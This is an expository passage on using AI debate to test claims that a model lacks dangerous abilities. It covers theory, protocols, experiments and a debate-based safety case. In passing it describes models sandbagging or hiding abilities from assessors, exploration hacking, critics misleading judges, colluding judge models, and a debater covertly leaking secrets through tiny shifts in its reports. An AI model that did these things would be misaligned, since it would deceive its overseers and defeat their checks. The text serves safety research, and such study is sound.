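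Mahran's theory supports similar arguments. A model that cannot distinguish two inputs must get at least one of them wrong if they need different answers. For example, a program that accepts only text receives nothing from a photograph, so it cannot reliably answer questions that depend on the photograph. A judge can check this from the program's design. Adding a tool that describes photographs in words may remove the limit, so the certificate covers only a stated combination of model and tools.

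Such a requirement is much harder to find for the dangers that safety cases address. Filtering does not provide one for biological weapons, because a model can draw on knowledge in its prompt as well as knowledge stored in its weights, as O'Brien and colleagues' experiment shows. The CrowdStrike failure suggested a similar gap in Google DeepMind's argument about scheming.

Physical requirements are easier to defend. Nobody can build a virus without materials and equipment, and an inspector can check whether a model controls a laboratory. If it does not, that supports the claim that the model cannot build a virus entirely by itself, but it does not show how much the model could help someone who has a laboratory. The argument would also have to rule out the model paying or persuading somebody else to do the work.

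## What debate theory says about proving "can" and "cannot"

When no single requirement rules out every method, a developer can still have an opponent try to refute the claim that a model cannot do something. Debate between AI systems is based on this idea. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* as a way to train AI systems on questions that are too hard for people to judge directly. Each debater gives an answer, the debaters take turns making short statements, and a judge picks the winner. The proposal rests on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues treat that claim as a question for experiments, but they also proved what debate could achieve if both sides played perfectly.

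Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, disagree about whether a certain model can write a working exploit. Alice claims that no method in a set E gets the model to do it. Bob names a method from E, and the judge runs it. Bob wins if the method works, which is possible only if Alice's claim is false. If Alice instead claims that the model can write the exploit, she has to name the method.

The judge has tried only one method but can be sure about all the others, provided that Bob would have found a working method if there was one. This condition means that d, the probability of finding an ability that is there, is 100% in the formula for failed tests. The simplest theory of debate assumes this, but no real red team can promise it.

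### Debaters without limits

Some questions take more than one move to debate. For example, to debate "Can the defenders set up this network so that no attack succeeds?", Alice names a set-up, Bob names an attack on it, and the judge checks who wins. If the defenders can also respond to the attack, the debate needs a third move, and each further response adds another.

Irving and colleagues proved that debates between perfect players can settle any question in a class called PSPACE. This class contains the yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer, given unlimited time, using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. One such question is whether any twenty-token prompt makes a model write a working exploit. A computer could never finish trying the roughly 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts, but it would only have to remember which prompt it was on and whether any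 had worked so far.

The computer could output "cannot" as easily as "can" at the end of that search. The same is true of every question in PSPACE, because reversing the final answer takes no extra memory. Perfect debaters can therefore settle a universal negative whenever they can settle the corresponding positive claim.

Debaters can also settle what would happen in a run too long for the judge to watch. Suppose Alice says how a computation of a million steps ends. She also has to say what state it is in halfway through. If her final answer is wrong, one of the two halves contains an error, and Bob says which. They split that half in the same way, and after about 20 splits they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check. Irving and colleagues point out that this works only if the computation involves no chance. They use the same trick to count the prime numbers below some limit,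 and debaters could use it to count how many methods in E work.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, write out what a debate must guarantee. Let Alice argue for "cannot" and Bob for "can", with a₁, a₂ and so on for her statements and b₁, b₂ and so on for his. Then:

- If the model can do the task: ∀a₁ ∃b₁ … ∀aₖ ∃bₖ such that the judge decides "can". (Whatever Alice says, Bob has a winning reply.)
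- If the model cannot do it: ∃a₁ ∀b₁ … ∃aₖ ∀bₖ such that the judge decides "cannot". (Alice has statements that win whatever Bob replies.)

Swapping "for every" and "there is" turns each line into the other, and the definitions of ability and inability differ in the same way. So in any such game, exactly one side can force a win. The debate's designer has to make sure that this is always the honest side.

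The paper also measures the judge's work by debate query complexity, the smallest number of bits (ones and zeros) that the judge must read to be sure of reaching the right verdict. For a question a million bits long, the paper puts this at about 20. The judge can read so little because Alice writes out every step of the check that the judge would otherwise have made, and Bob gives the location of a step that he says is wrong. The judge reads that location, the step's two inputs and its result. This comes to 23 bits for a check with a million steps and 43 bits for one with a trillion. The count is the same whether the true answer is "can" or "cannot".

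These results need an exact definition of E and debaters with unlimited computing power. An honest Alice would in effect have to try all 10¹⁰⁰ prompts before the debate. Irving and colleagues call the comparison with PSPACE an analogy and do not expect real AI systems to reach PSPACE. The theorem does show that a weak judge can settle a universal negative with perfect help.

### One prover instead of two

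Without an opponent, Alice can still prove that the model has an ability by giving the judge a method that works. NP is the class of questions whose "yes" answers have quickly checkable proofs like this one. Alice has no comparable proof that every method fails. She could list the result of every attempt, but the list would be as long as E. Most computer scientists believe that for some questions in NP, a "no" answer has no short proof.

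A prover can prove more if the judge can ask questions. In 1992 Adi Shamir proved that a single untrusted prover can convince a judge of the answer to any question in PSPACE, including a negative answer, if they exchange enough messages. The method turns the question into equations and tests them at random points, where a lie would almost certainly show up. This requires the judge to have the exact code for whatever is being checked. In principle, the method could prove that no prompt of twenty tokens makes a model write a working exploit, if the judge had the model's weights and a program that tests exploits. The prover would need unlimited computing power.

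Shamir's theorem does not hold in general when the check depends on a black box, a source of answers that nobody can look inside, such as a human expert or a laboratory test. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) give this as the reason for having two AI systems compete in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. Debate does not require looking inside the black box, because Bob only has to point to the answer he disputes.

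Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate assumes two systems with equal abilities, one of which is telling the truth. They found two cases in which a judge can rely on a single prover despite the black box. In one, the black box's answers follow a simple algebraic pattern. In the other, the conclusion is robust, meaning it stays the same if a small share of the answers are wrong. For example, if errors in any tenth of the answers wouldn't change the conclusion, it can be false only if more than a tenth are wrong. If it is false, about 30 random spot-checks therefore have a 95% chance of finding an error.

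The claim that 99 strategies for breaking into a network all fail is not robust, because changing a single answer reverses it. The claim that one named strategy works also depends on a single answer, but the judge knows which answer to check.

### Debaters with limits

Real debaters cannot search everything, so the honest one needs a way to win with a realistic amount of work. In a 2023 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed debates in which the honest side needs only slightly more computation than the task takes, even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing power. They call this doubly-efficient debate because it limits the work of both the debaters and the judge.

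In one version of debate, which suits ability claims, Alice presents a witness and writes out a complete argument that it is genuine. Bob points to a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The theorem assumes that the honest debater already has the witness, so it does not count the work of finding one. This kind of debate could have helped with the attack on AES, which took two researchers nearly a month to check. A second AI system could have looked for errors in the argument, and the researchers could have concentrated on the steps it disputed.

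To argue that a model cannot do something, Alice can try every strategy, if the list is short, and use the record of results as her argument. Bob repeats the tests and points to any entry that is wrong, and the judge checks that entry. The judge then runs only one of the 99 tests, but Alice and Bob each still run all of them. If the claim covers all 6 × 10²⁹ combinations of the strategies, they would never finish.

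When the answers from human judges or tests vary, small errors in their probabilities can add up. Suppose Alice says that each of the 99 strategies has no chance of working, but each really has a chance of one in a thousand. If the strategies are independent, the chance that at least one works is 9.4%, so an error of 0.1 percentage points in each answer produces an error of more than nine points in the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the largest possible magnification of error K, and the number of human judgments in their protocol grows with K². Here K is about 99, so the number is almost 10,000 times what it would be with a K of 1. The theorem limits how fast the number grows but does not guarantee that it is small. Even at a K of 1, the constants in the published protocol call for millions of judgments if Bob disputes a step.

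Doubly-efficient debate also requires Alice to write out the entire argument in steps that people can check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) points out that such an argument could be far longer than the AI system's reasoning. For instance, a model may answer quickly using a rule of thumb it learned from its training data, but people might have to go through much of that data to confirm the rule.

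The natural remedy is to write out only the part in dispute. Alice divides her claim into a few subclaims, Bob disputes one, she divides that one further, and they continue until they reach something the judge can check. This works only if Bob knows which subclaim is false.

### Flaws that nobody can find

In 2020, Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* reported on tests of this kind of debate with people as both debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an "obfuscated argument", whose conclusion both debaters knew to be false but whose flaw neither could find. They believed they could construct one for every physics question they had been studying.

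Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. A quick test shows that it is not prime, without revealing its factors. Alice claims that it is prime. She divides the range of possible factors into intervals and claims, for each one, that it contains no factor. Bob knows from the quick test that she is wrong, but to say which interval contains a factor, he would have to do most of the work of factoring the number. If he picks an interval at random, Alice's subclaim about it is probably true.

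Alice's claim that no number in the range is a factor is a universal negative, as is a claim that a model cannot do something. Something similar could happen in a debate about a model. Bob may have good reason to believe that the model can break into a network, perhaps because it has broken into several like it, but not know how it would do so. Alice lists the known strategies and says that each fails. If some unusual combination would work, Bob could still lose the debate even if he is sure that her conclusion is false.

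The judge cannot reject every long argument that depends on all its steps being right, because many true arguments do too. A dishonest Bob can respond to one of these true arguments by saying that it must contain a mistake he can't locate. Checking a few steps probably won show whether he is right, because almost all the steps in an obfuscated argument are correct too. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can be trusted only with arguments that are small enough for the debaters to find any flaw, or robust enough to be right unless they have many flaws.

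They also describe a partial solution. If the judge has reason to think that Bob would have found a flaw in an argument of this kind, his failure to find one is evidence that there is none. The same reasoning applies to failed tests. But the honest debater may know how likely Bob was to find a flaw only from long experience, and have no argument for it that the judge could check.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggests letting Bob set Alice a similar problem in which he has planted a solution. In the example of the large number, Bob could multiply two primes and ask Alice to find one of them from the product. If she can't, she probably had no way of knowing that there were no factors in her intervals. For an inability claim, he could hide a weakness in a similar network and see whether she finds it. This resembles the tests in which researchers hide an ability in a model and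 see whether assessors can bring it out. The paper gives some problems where the idea works and others where it fails, so it is not yet a general solution.

### Putting odds on the flaw

Bob may not need to find the flaw if he can say how likely it is to be in each place. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give him that task. They first published their protocol in June 2025 and corrected an error in its main theorem in July 2026. It works as follows:

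1. Alice says whether the main claim is true, and Bob gives a probability that it is.
2. Alice divides the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true, and how likely the various combinations are.
4. Alice picks a subclaim for the next round and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high or too low.
5. They repeat this until the subclaim is simple enough for a person to judge.

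Alice gains points if she is right about the direction of Bob's error and loses points if she is wrong. The bigger the error, the more she gains. In the early rounds, the protocol compares Bob's estimates with those from the previous round. It compares them with human judgment only in the last round.

Suppose Alice falsely claims that all 99 strategies fail. One of them works, but neither debater knows which. Bob can give each strategy a 1 in 99 chance of working. Whichever one Alice picks will probably fail, so Bob's estimate will be off by only about 1%, and she gains almost nothing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare Bob to a code reviewer who suspects a bug. The reviewer can refuse to be convinced until there are enough tests, without having to find the bug.

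Now suppose that Alice is telling the truth and all 99 strategies do fail. A dishonest Bob can give exactly the same estimates. Each is again off by only about 1%, yet together they imply that the model can certainly break in. Because each error is so small, Alice cannot show that Bob is badly wrong, and the protocol rejects her argument even though it is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this so that the protocol also rejects the false argument that looks just like it. For inability claims, this means that people may treat a harmless model as dangerous.

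To win, Alice needs a stable argument, meaning one in which small errors in the parts cannot change the conclusion much. An argument is ρ-stable (ρ is the Greek letter rho) if, whenever each subclaim's probability of being wrong is at most ε, the conclusion's probability of being wrong is at most ρ × ε. In the example, ε is 1/99 and the conclusion is certain to be wrong, so ρ is at least 99.

The theorem's main results are also limited to questions for which both "yes" and "no" have proofs that people could check with enough time. Whether a number is prime is one such question, because either answer has a short proof. A working method proves that a model can do a task, but if the model cannot, Alice needs a proof of the inability. Debate may make that proof easier to check, but it does not supply one. Nobody yet knows how to produce such a proof for the dangers that safety cases address.

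The guarantee also applies only on average over many questions, not to each one. The theorem allows Bob to choose his strategy after Alice has settled on hers. The limit on the size of his strategy includes a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims per round, because he has to consider every combination of true and false subclaims. This factor is 64 for two subclaims but about 10⁸⁹ for 99. Alice could repeatedly divide the strategies in two, which would take about seven rounds, but this does not make the argument more stable, because the possible errors multiply from round to round. UK AISI adds that the protocol gives up the counterarguments of the original debate, and lists restoring them as an open problem.

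### How sensitive an argument is

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) introduced a simpler protocol for the same kind of argument. Alice divides her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob then either shows that the argument is too sensitive to errors, in which case Alice loses, or picks a random subclaim to dispute. The protocol's guarantee holds for each question separately, unlike the earlier one, and honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does.

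Their measure of sensitivity starts from the answers that Alice has given. A sensitive block is any set of answers that would reverse the conclusion if they all turned out to be wrong. Bob puts a weight tᵢ on each answer i, so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. The sensitivity ρ is the smallest total weight that achieves this:

ρ = min Σ tᵢ, where every tᵢ ≥ 0 and the weights in each sensitive block sum to at least 1

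This quantity's full name is fractional block sensitivity. It determines Bob's chances of finding an error when he does not know where it is. He picks an answer at random, with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, correcting all her wrong answers would reverse it, so the wrong answers form a sensitive block and have a combined weight of at least 1. The total weight is ρ, so Bob picks a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ.

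Li and colleagues do not discuss whether models have particular abilities. Their examples are about research papers that support or contradict a scientific claim, and applying the measure to the 99 strategies is an extension of their work. It gives the following results:

- **One strategy works, and Alice names it.** Her conclusion is wrong only if that one answer is wrong. Bob puts a weight of 1 on it and 0 on the rest, so ρ is 1.
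- **Most of the strategies fail, and Alice says that 66 of the 99 do.** At least 17 of the 66 would have to work to reverse the conclusion. Bob puts a weight of 1/17 on each of the 66, so ρ is 66/17, or about 4.
- **All 99 strategies fail.** Any one error reverses the conclusion, so each answer needs a weight of 1, and ρ is 99.

A narrow majority can be almost as sensitive as unanimity. If Alice says that only 50 of the 99 fail, one error can reverse the majority, and ρ is 50.

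Real arguments usually have several levels. Suppose there are 99 strategies, 99 ways of carrying out each strategy and 99 variants of each way, which makes 970,299 variants in all. To catch a lie, Bob then has to pick out a wrong answer three times in a row, so in the worst case his chance of catching it is 1/ρ³.

| Alice's claim at each level | Sensitivity of one level | Sensitivity over three levels |
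|---|---|---|
| A named item works | 1 | 1 |
| Most items fail, and about two-thirds do | about 4 | about 64 |
| Most items fail, and 50 of 99 do | 50 | 125,000 |
| All items fail | 99 | about 970,000 |

To have a 95% chance of catching a lie, Bob needs about three times as many debates as the figure in the last column, except in the first row, where one is enough. He needs about 190 debates for the two-thirds majority and 2.9 million for "all items fail". In the last case, testing every variant would take the judge less effort than holding debates with random picks.

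A better protocol would not help much. Li and colleagues proved that if Bob and the judge can learn the answers only by asking a black box, the number of questions they need is at least proportional to ρ raised to the number of levels. For "all items fail" over three levels, with at most a 5% chance of error, this is about 870,000 questions.

These figures apply only when Bob is searching blindly. If he knows that a certain variant works, he picks the strategy and the way that lead to it, and the judge tests that variant once. The sensitivity of an inability claim therefore matters most when Bob suspects an ability but cannot demonstrate it. The original theory avoids this situation by assuming that Bob can find any flaw.

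### Making an inability claim less sensitive

Alice can lower the figure by giving a reason that covers all the strategies at once, such as a bottleneck of the sort discussed in the previous section. For example, she might argue that every strategy requires an administrator's password and that the model cannot get one. Her claim then depends on two subclaims instead of 99, so ρ is 2, and over three levels of the same kind it is 8.

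But she has to support the first subclaim with something other than a list. If her only evidence that every strategy requires the password is that she has checked all 99, she could still be wrong about any of them, and she could also be wrong about the password. She might instead point to the network's design, if it gives nobody access without the password.

Extra opinions are less useful than they seem. They make the verdict on each strategy more reliable, but one wrong verdict is still enough to make the whole claim false. Suppose Alice asks five experts about each strategy and goes with the majority, and all five say that each strategy fails. One expert's careless mistake can no longer reverse the conclusion, but three mistakes about the same strategy can, so each of the 495 opinions needs a weight of 1/3, and ρ rises to 165.

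Alice's other option is to claim less. If she says that all 99 strategies fail but concludes only that fewer than 25 work, her conclusion is false only if she is wrong about at least 25 of them. The sensitivity is then 99/25, or about 4, and over three levels it is about 62 instead of 970,000.

However, the weaker conclusion can be true even if 24 strategies work, and an attacker needs only one. The share that can work also grows with each level. If Alice counts a strategy as working only when at least 25 of its 99 ways work, and a way as working only when at least 25 of its 99 variants do, then her conclusion could still be true with up to 548,424 of the 970,299 variants working, which is more than half. Debaters can check this claim easily because it rules out so little.

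A threshold is more suitable when the claim is about a number, such as a test score. In the invented example from the cyber template, the model solved 12 of 50 challenges and the danger level was 20. At least 8 of its 38 failures would have to be mistaken to reverse the conclusion that the model is below that level, so the sensitivity is 38/8, or 4.75. If the model had solved 18 challenges, two mistakes among the 32 failures would reverse the conclusion, and the sensitivity would be 16. A wide safety margin therefore makes a score easier to defend in a debate as well as more reassuring. But the debate would settle only what the model scored. The further claim that no model with such a score can cause the harm is still a universal negative.

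### What the judge can ask

The lower limit that Li and colleagues proved depends on treating the judge's answers as a black box. If debaters had an exact definition of success and a theory connecting it to the model's weights, they could get around the limit by reasoning from the definition, as in OpenAI's proof about matrix multiplication. Li and colleagues think this is implausible when success depends on human judgment, because somebody would more or less have to read the code behind that judgment. They suggest looking for a weaker assumption about the judge that would still allow better protocols.

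All of these theorems also assume that the black box's answers are true. In a debate about a model's abilities, that answer is often the result of running the model. If Bob names a method that would work for an attacker, but the model underperforms when the judge tries it, the judge will see the method fail and decide for Alice. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues listed black boxes that answer some questions wrongly as an open problem. Their protocol allows for judgments that vary by chance, but not for a model that fails exactly when somebody is testing it.

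The two debaters may also have the same blind spots, particularly if they are copies of one model. Theorists usually give Alice and Bob equal abilities so that neither can hide a flaw from the other. That protects the judge against an Alice who knows about a hundredth strategy and keeps quiet. But if neither debater has thought of that strategy, Bob has no particular reason to object to a list of the other 99, and an honest Alice can win with a false claim.

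## Debating a stronger model's dangerous abilities in practice

To hold a debate about what a model cannot do, assessors have to choose the debaters, decide what earns them points and set limits on what the judge may run. Suppose the claim is that, without retraining, no prompt or scaffold gets a certain model to exploit a certain kind of software flaw in at least 1% of attempts. Alice defends the claim and Bob attacks it. The debate could go as follows:

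1. Bob concedes or submits a method, meaning a prompt with any tools and scaffold that it needs.
2. The judge picks practice programs that Bob has not seen and runs the method on the tested model 300 times in a sealed environment, which is usually enough to reveal a 1% success rate.
3. Alice may argue that a success broke the rules, for instance because the scaffold downloaded a ready-made exploit.
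4. If a success stands, Bob wins. Otherwise Alice does.

The judge picks the programs after Bob submits his method. Otherwise, Bob could write the exploit himself and put it in the prompt, which would be evidence of his ability rather than the tested model's. Letting one success decide the debate is cautious, since a method with a success rate below 1% can also succeed by chance.

In this form, the debate is little more than automated red-teaming with a judge. Alice does not have to be persuasive, because the judge can decide from the test results. Her arguments become important when the judge cannot run the test.

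Bob could be a copy of the tested model or a different model. A copy has all of the tested model's knowledge, which matters if the tested model is better at hacking than its assessors. A different model may suggest other methods and has less reason to protect the tested one, but it may also be weaker.

### What a silent opponent shows

The meaning of Bob's silence depends partly on how he is rewarded. Suppose that he gains one point for a method that works, loses c points for one that fails and gets nothing for conceding. On average, he then gains from submitting a method only if he thinks its chance of working is above c/(1 + c). If c is 1, he will submit neither of two methods that he gives a 40% chance each, even though, if they are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one works. If c is 1/99, he will submit any method that he gives more than a 1% chance, so the judge may have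 to test about 100 methods, in 30,000 attempts, for each one that works.

Without a penalty, Bob may always object. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google DeepMind model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions. A weaker model judged each solution eight times. The solver's reward was its share of the votes, and the critic got the rest. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, even when its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions. Assessors learn nothing from such a critic's objections until they check them.

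If Bob's method works, it is a witness that disproves the claim of inability, whatever his identity or motives. If he offers nothing that works, the judge has to estimate how likely he was to reveal a method if there was one. As an invented example, suppose there is a 90% chance that he tried, a 60% chance that he would have found the method if he tried, and a 90% chance that the judge would have confirmed it. Multiplying these gives a 49% chance that the debate would have revealed the ability if it existed. Bob's failure would therefore lower the judge's estimate that the model has the ability only from, say, 30% to about 18%.

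Bob may fail to find a method because a model that can do a task may not know what would get it to do the task. Human researchers devised the scaffold that let GPT-4 Turbo exploit buffer overflows, and a copy of GPT-4 Turbo in Bob's place might not have thought of it. Bob may also argue badly. Geoffrey Irving, who helped invent debate, says in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours that current models manage only a few turns of adversarial argument before their accuracy decays. This matters less when Bob only has to name a method than when the debaters have to work through a long argument.

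Bob may also not try to find a method. A model that hides an ability from assessors has the same reason to hide it when it plays Bob, so a copy is most likely to stay silent in the case that assessors worry about. A debate between copies needs the model to cooperate twice, because Bob has to look for a method and the tested model has to make an effort when the judge runs that method.

Kenton and colleagues studied a mild version of this problem by instructing the critic to mislead the judge. At first, the critic often missed blatant errors or accepted plainly wrong mathematics. Further training with a weakened judge did not make the critic honest. It kept inventing errors in correct solutions, and the judge believed it. Because the critic was following an instruction, the experiment does not show how a model with its own reasons for misleading the judge would respond to training.

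A copy is also likely to overlook whatever the tested model overlooks. A missed method can still be dangerous if people working with the model think of it, or if the model comes up with it later in a situation that the debate did not reproduce. Using several different models as Bob reduces this risk if they overlook different things.

Finally, Bob may describe a method that the judge cannot safely check. If he says that a certain series of prompts would get the model to guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, nobody should try it. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* notes that realistic tests of manipulation need human participants, so checking a method of manipulating people means letting the model try it on somebody. Without a good proxy task, the judge can rely only on what Alice and Bob say.

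### How well judges do with arguments alone

Early experiments on whether debate helps such judges had mixed results. In 2024 Khan and colleagues found that it helped judges answer questions about a text that only the debaters could read. The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues found smaller and less consistent benefits when the judge had the same information as the debaters but less skill. A debate about a dangerous ability would often resemble the second case, because the assessors can read Bob's method but may not know enough to tell whether it would work.

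*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied that case with 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. A strong model proposed an answer and argued for it. A second copy, the critic, agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. The researchers compared this with "consultancy", in which the judge hears only from the proposer. They scored the judges out of 100 using macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct answers and wrong ones. They also reviewed a selection of correct verdicts to see how often the judge had worked through the problem instead of relying on the debaters.

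| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change in score with a critic | Correct verdicts the judge had checked, without and with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99%, 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 (not significant) | 82%, 31% |
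| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) | 67%, 53% |

In the three pairings that gained, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the unaided judge, and the judge checked less often when it had a critic. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. The gain for Qwen3.5-122B also fell to 7.3 points with a simpler judge prompt.

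Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Further rounds of rebuttal changed few verdicts and did not improve the scores. That is encouraging for a debate in which Bob's main job is to name a method. But when the critics were wrong, they had usually endorsed a bad answer rather than attacked a good one, even though no one had told them to mislead.

People can also benefit from debate on subjects they know little about. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 took opposite sides on statements about little-known developments in science and technology, such as the risks of "mirror life". Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the general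 topic.

In the basic version, the judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, a statistically significant increase. Among people who heard from a single AI adviser arguing for one answer, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The two groups ended only nine points apart, which could be chance with about 90 people in one and 80 in the other. Combining several people's verdicts, with more weight for those who were more confident, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. About a third of the verdicts were still wrong, far too many for a safety case to rely on.

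The results for AI judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this could be due to chance. Elasky and colleagues may have found better results because a judge can work through a puzzle or a program but cannot derive facts about supersonic aircraft from a transcript. If so, AI judges are likely to struggle most with the claims about dangerous abilities that nobody can test.

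A judge who cannot check the arguments can also be swayed by rhetoric. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read AI-written debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an early statement meant to anchor the reader's judgment. The evidence in the story stayed the same, but verdicts shifted by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used these tricks, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers kept only manipulated debates that swayed at least one of six AI models, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect. Every participant read a debate, so the experiment does not show whether they would have judged better without one.

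Training can teach debaters such tricks. When Kenton and colleagues set no limit on the length of critiques, the critic wrote longer and longer ones and won on almost all problems, whether or not the solution was correct. With a limit of up to 150 words, the solver's best accuracy in debate was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded it for correct answers. More importantly, accuracy in debate stayed near its peak as training went on, whereas without a critic it fell because the solver learned to fool the judge.

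The 150-word limit may prevent a critic from explaining a subtle point, and a method for attacking a computer network could easily need more words. The researchers also found that a critic could learn to recognise wrong answers much faster than it could learn to convince the judge that they were wrong. In a debate about an ability, Bob might therefore know of a real danger and still lose, or win with a danger that he made up. Running his method would show whether the danger is real, provided that the tested model does its best.

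### The nearest thing to a debate about inability

The debaters in these experiments argued over mathematics, programs, puzzles, stories and scientific facts rather than what a model can do, and the researchers knew the right answers. No published study appears to have had AI systems debate a claim that a model lacks an ability. Researchers could run such a study on models with a known hidden ability, as they do to test elicitation, and on models that truly lack it. Counting how often Bob exposes the ability would show how strongly his failure to expose one suggests that a model lacks it.

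In the closest example, people argued both sides. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, the reviewers set out to show that the system was not safe to use. They wrote three "counter-cases", each a structured argument against an important part of Google DeepMind's case. In one, they argued that the tests could not establish inability, partly because the company had not ruled out sandbagging. They judged the results to be moderate evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the skills on the tests themselves, but only weak evidence that it lacked them in real use.

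The review found gaps in the argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, but it did not produce a witness to show that the model could. A debate about inability therefore needs at least three possible verdicts: Bob has demonstrated the ability, Alice's argument has survived his attacks, or Bob has found a hole in the argument without demonstrating the ability. If the judge can only choose a winner, the third result looks the same as one of the others.

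The review also covered only one round. DeepMind clarified its main claim at the start and could comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers say that with closer contact they might have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information before doing more work. AI systems could make such exchanges faster. Language models already help engineers write safety cases and look for reasons their claims might fail, and *LLMs as Judges* (2025) explores using them to review whole cases.

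### A safety case built on debate

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) is the most developed plan for using debate in a safety case. It describes an imagined AI agent, somewhat better than people, that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours, sends back a paper and is then reset. The main danger is that it sabotages the research, for example by faking results. The sketch assumes that the agent is able to do this and argues that it will not, because training through debate has made it honest, meaning that it gives correct answers.

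The argument has four main claims:

1. **The agent has learned to debate well.** Training has brought both debaters close to their best possible strategies.
2. **Debating well means being honest.** When both sides play close to their best, the agent's answers are wrong in no more than a small share of cases.
3. **The agent stays honest in use.** The company keeps judging its work by debate and retraining it, so the share of errors stays below a set limit.
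4. **A few errors cannot do serious harm.** Sabotage would take more wrong actions than the limit allows before the next reset.

For example, if the agent takes 1,000 actions per run and at most 0.1% of them are wrong, it takes about one wrong action on average. If sabotage needs at least 20 wrong actions, the company has a wide margin. Buhl and colleagues assume that every error does as much damage as possible, so they do not have to argue that the errors are innocent.

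The first claim raises the problem of the silent opponent again. A debater might avoid a winning argument so that training does not reinforce it, which researchers call exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues want an "exploration guarantee", meaning evidence that the models are not passing up large rewards this way, but say that nobody yet knows how to get a robust one. One of their ideas is to keep training Bob while Alice stays fixed. If Alice's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that she was already playing her best. The same method could help test an inability claim, since assessors could keep training Bob to find methods and see whether he starts to succeed. If he did not, a better search might still succeed.

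The second claim needs human judges who don't make serious systematic errors. It also needs a form of debate that copes with obfuscated arguments, which in turn requires stable arguments. The experiments by Liu and colleagues suggest that the requirement for human judges will be hard to meet. Buhl and colleagues themselves conclude that the overall argument is not strong with current techniques.

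A developer would have to change more than the wording of the conclusion to turn this sketch into a case for inability. The fourth claim tolerates occasional errors, but a single overlooked method makes an inability claim false. In the earlier example with 970,299 variants of an attack, a debate that gave the right verdict on 99.9% of them would still get about 970 wrong. The third claim depends on the company's control over the model, so it does not cover somebody who has a copy of the weights and retrains the model. The developer would also need evidence that Bob would have found any method that an attacker or the model itself might use, not just that he had reported every method he knew of.

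An honest agent could help in a more modest way, by answering questions about its own abilities. If it said it could write a certain exploit, assessors could ask it to write one, but a sincere denial might still be wrong because the agent had never tried with the right tools.

The sketch also still relies on an inability claim. People cannot judge every debate during training, so another AI model stands in for them. That model could scheme too, perhaps together with the agent. Buhl and colleagues suggest using tests of the stand-in's reasoning and deception to argue that it is not capable enough to deceive its developers. They leave open whether this argument would work for a model good enough to serve as a judge.

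### What a truthful debate can give away

Even a debate that reaches the right verdict can reveal too much. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a debater can usually support a true claim in many ways and is free to choose among them. In one of their examples, a debater proves that a bridge is unsafe with accurate evidence, but it selects evidence that also hints at neglected maintenance, which the judge never asked about.

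This can happen even without a deliberate choice. Suppose a list has two halves, and one contains three-quarters of the items that meet some condition. A debater who must name one of these items picks among them at random. The answer is always correct, but 75% of the time it comes from the half with more of them. After nine such answers, a reader who guesses that this is the half most of the answers came from will be right about 95% of the time.

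A debater can also send information deliberately. In the version of debate that Holland and colleagues analyse, Alice reports a probability in each round, and Bob can challenge it if it is too far off. She can pass on a secret by shifting each report slightly up or down to encode it. If the shifts are small enough, Bob has no grounds for a challenge and her chances of winning hardly change. The amount she reveals grows at least in proportion to the number of rounds and the square of the shift, until she has revealed the whole secret. A debate with many rounds can therefore leak a lot even when each shift is too small to notice.

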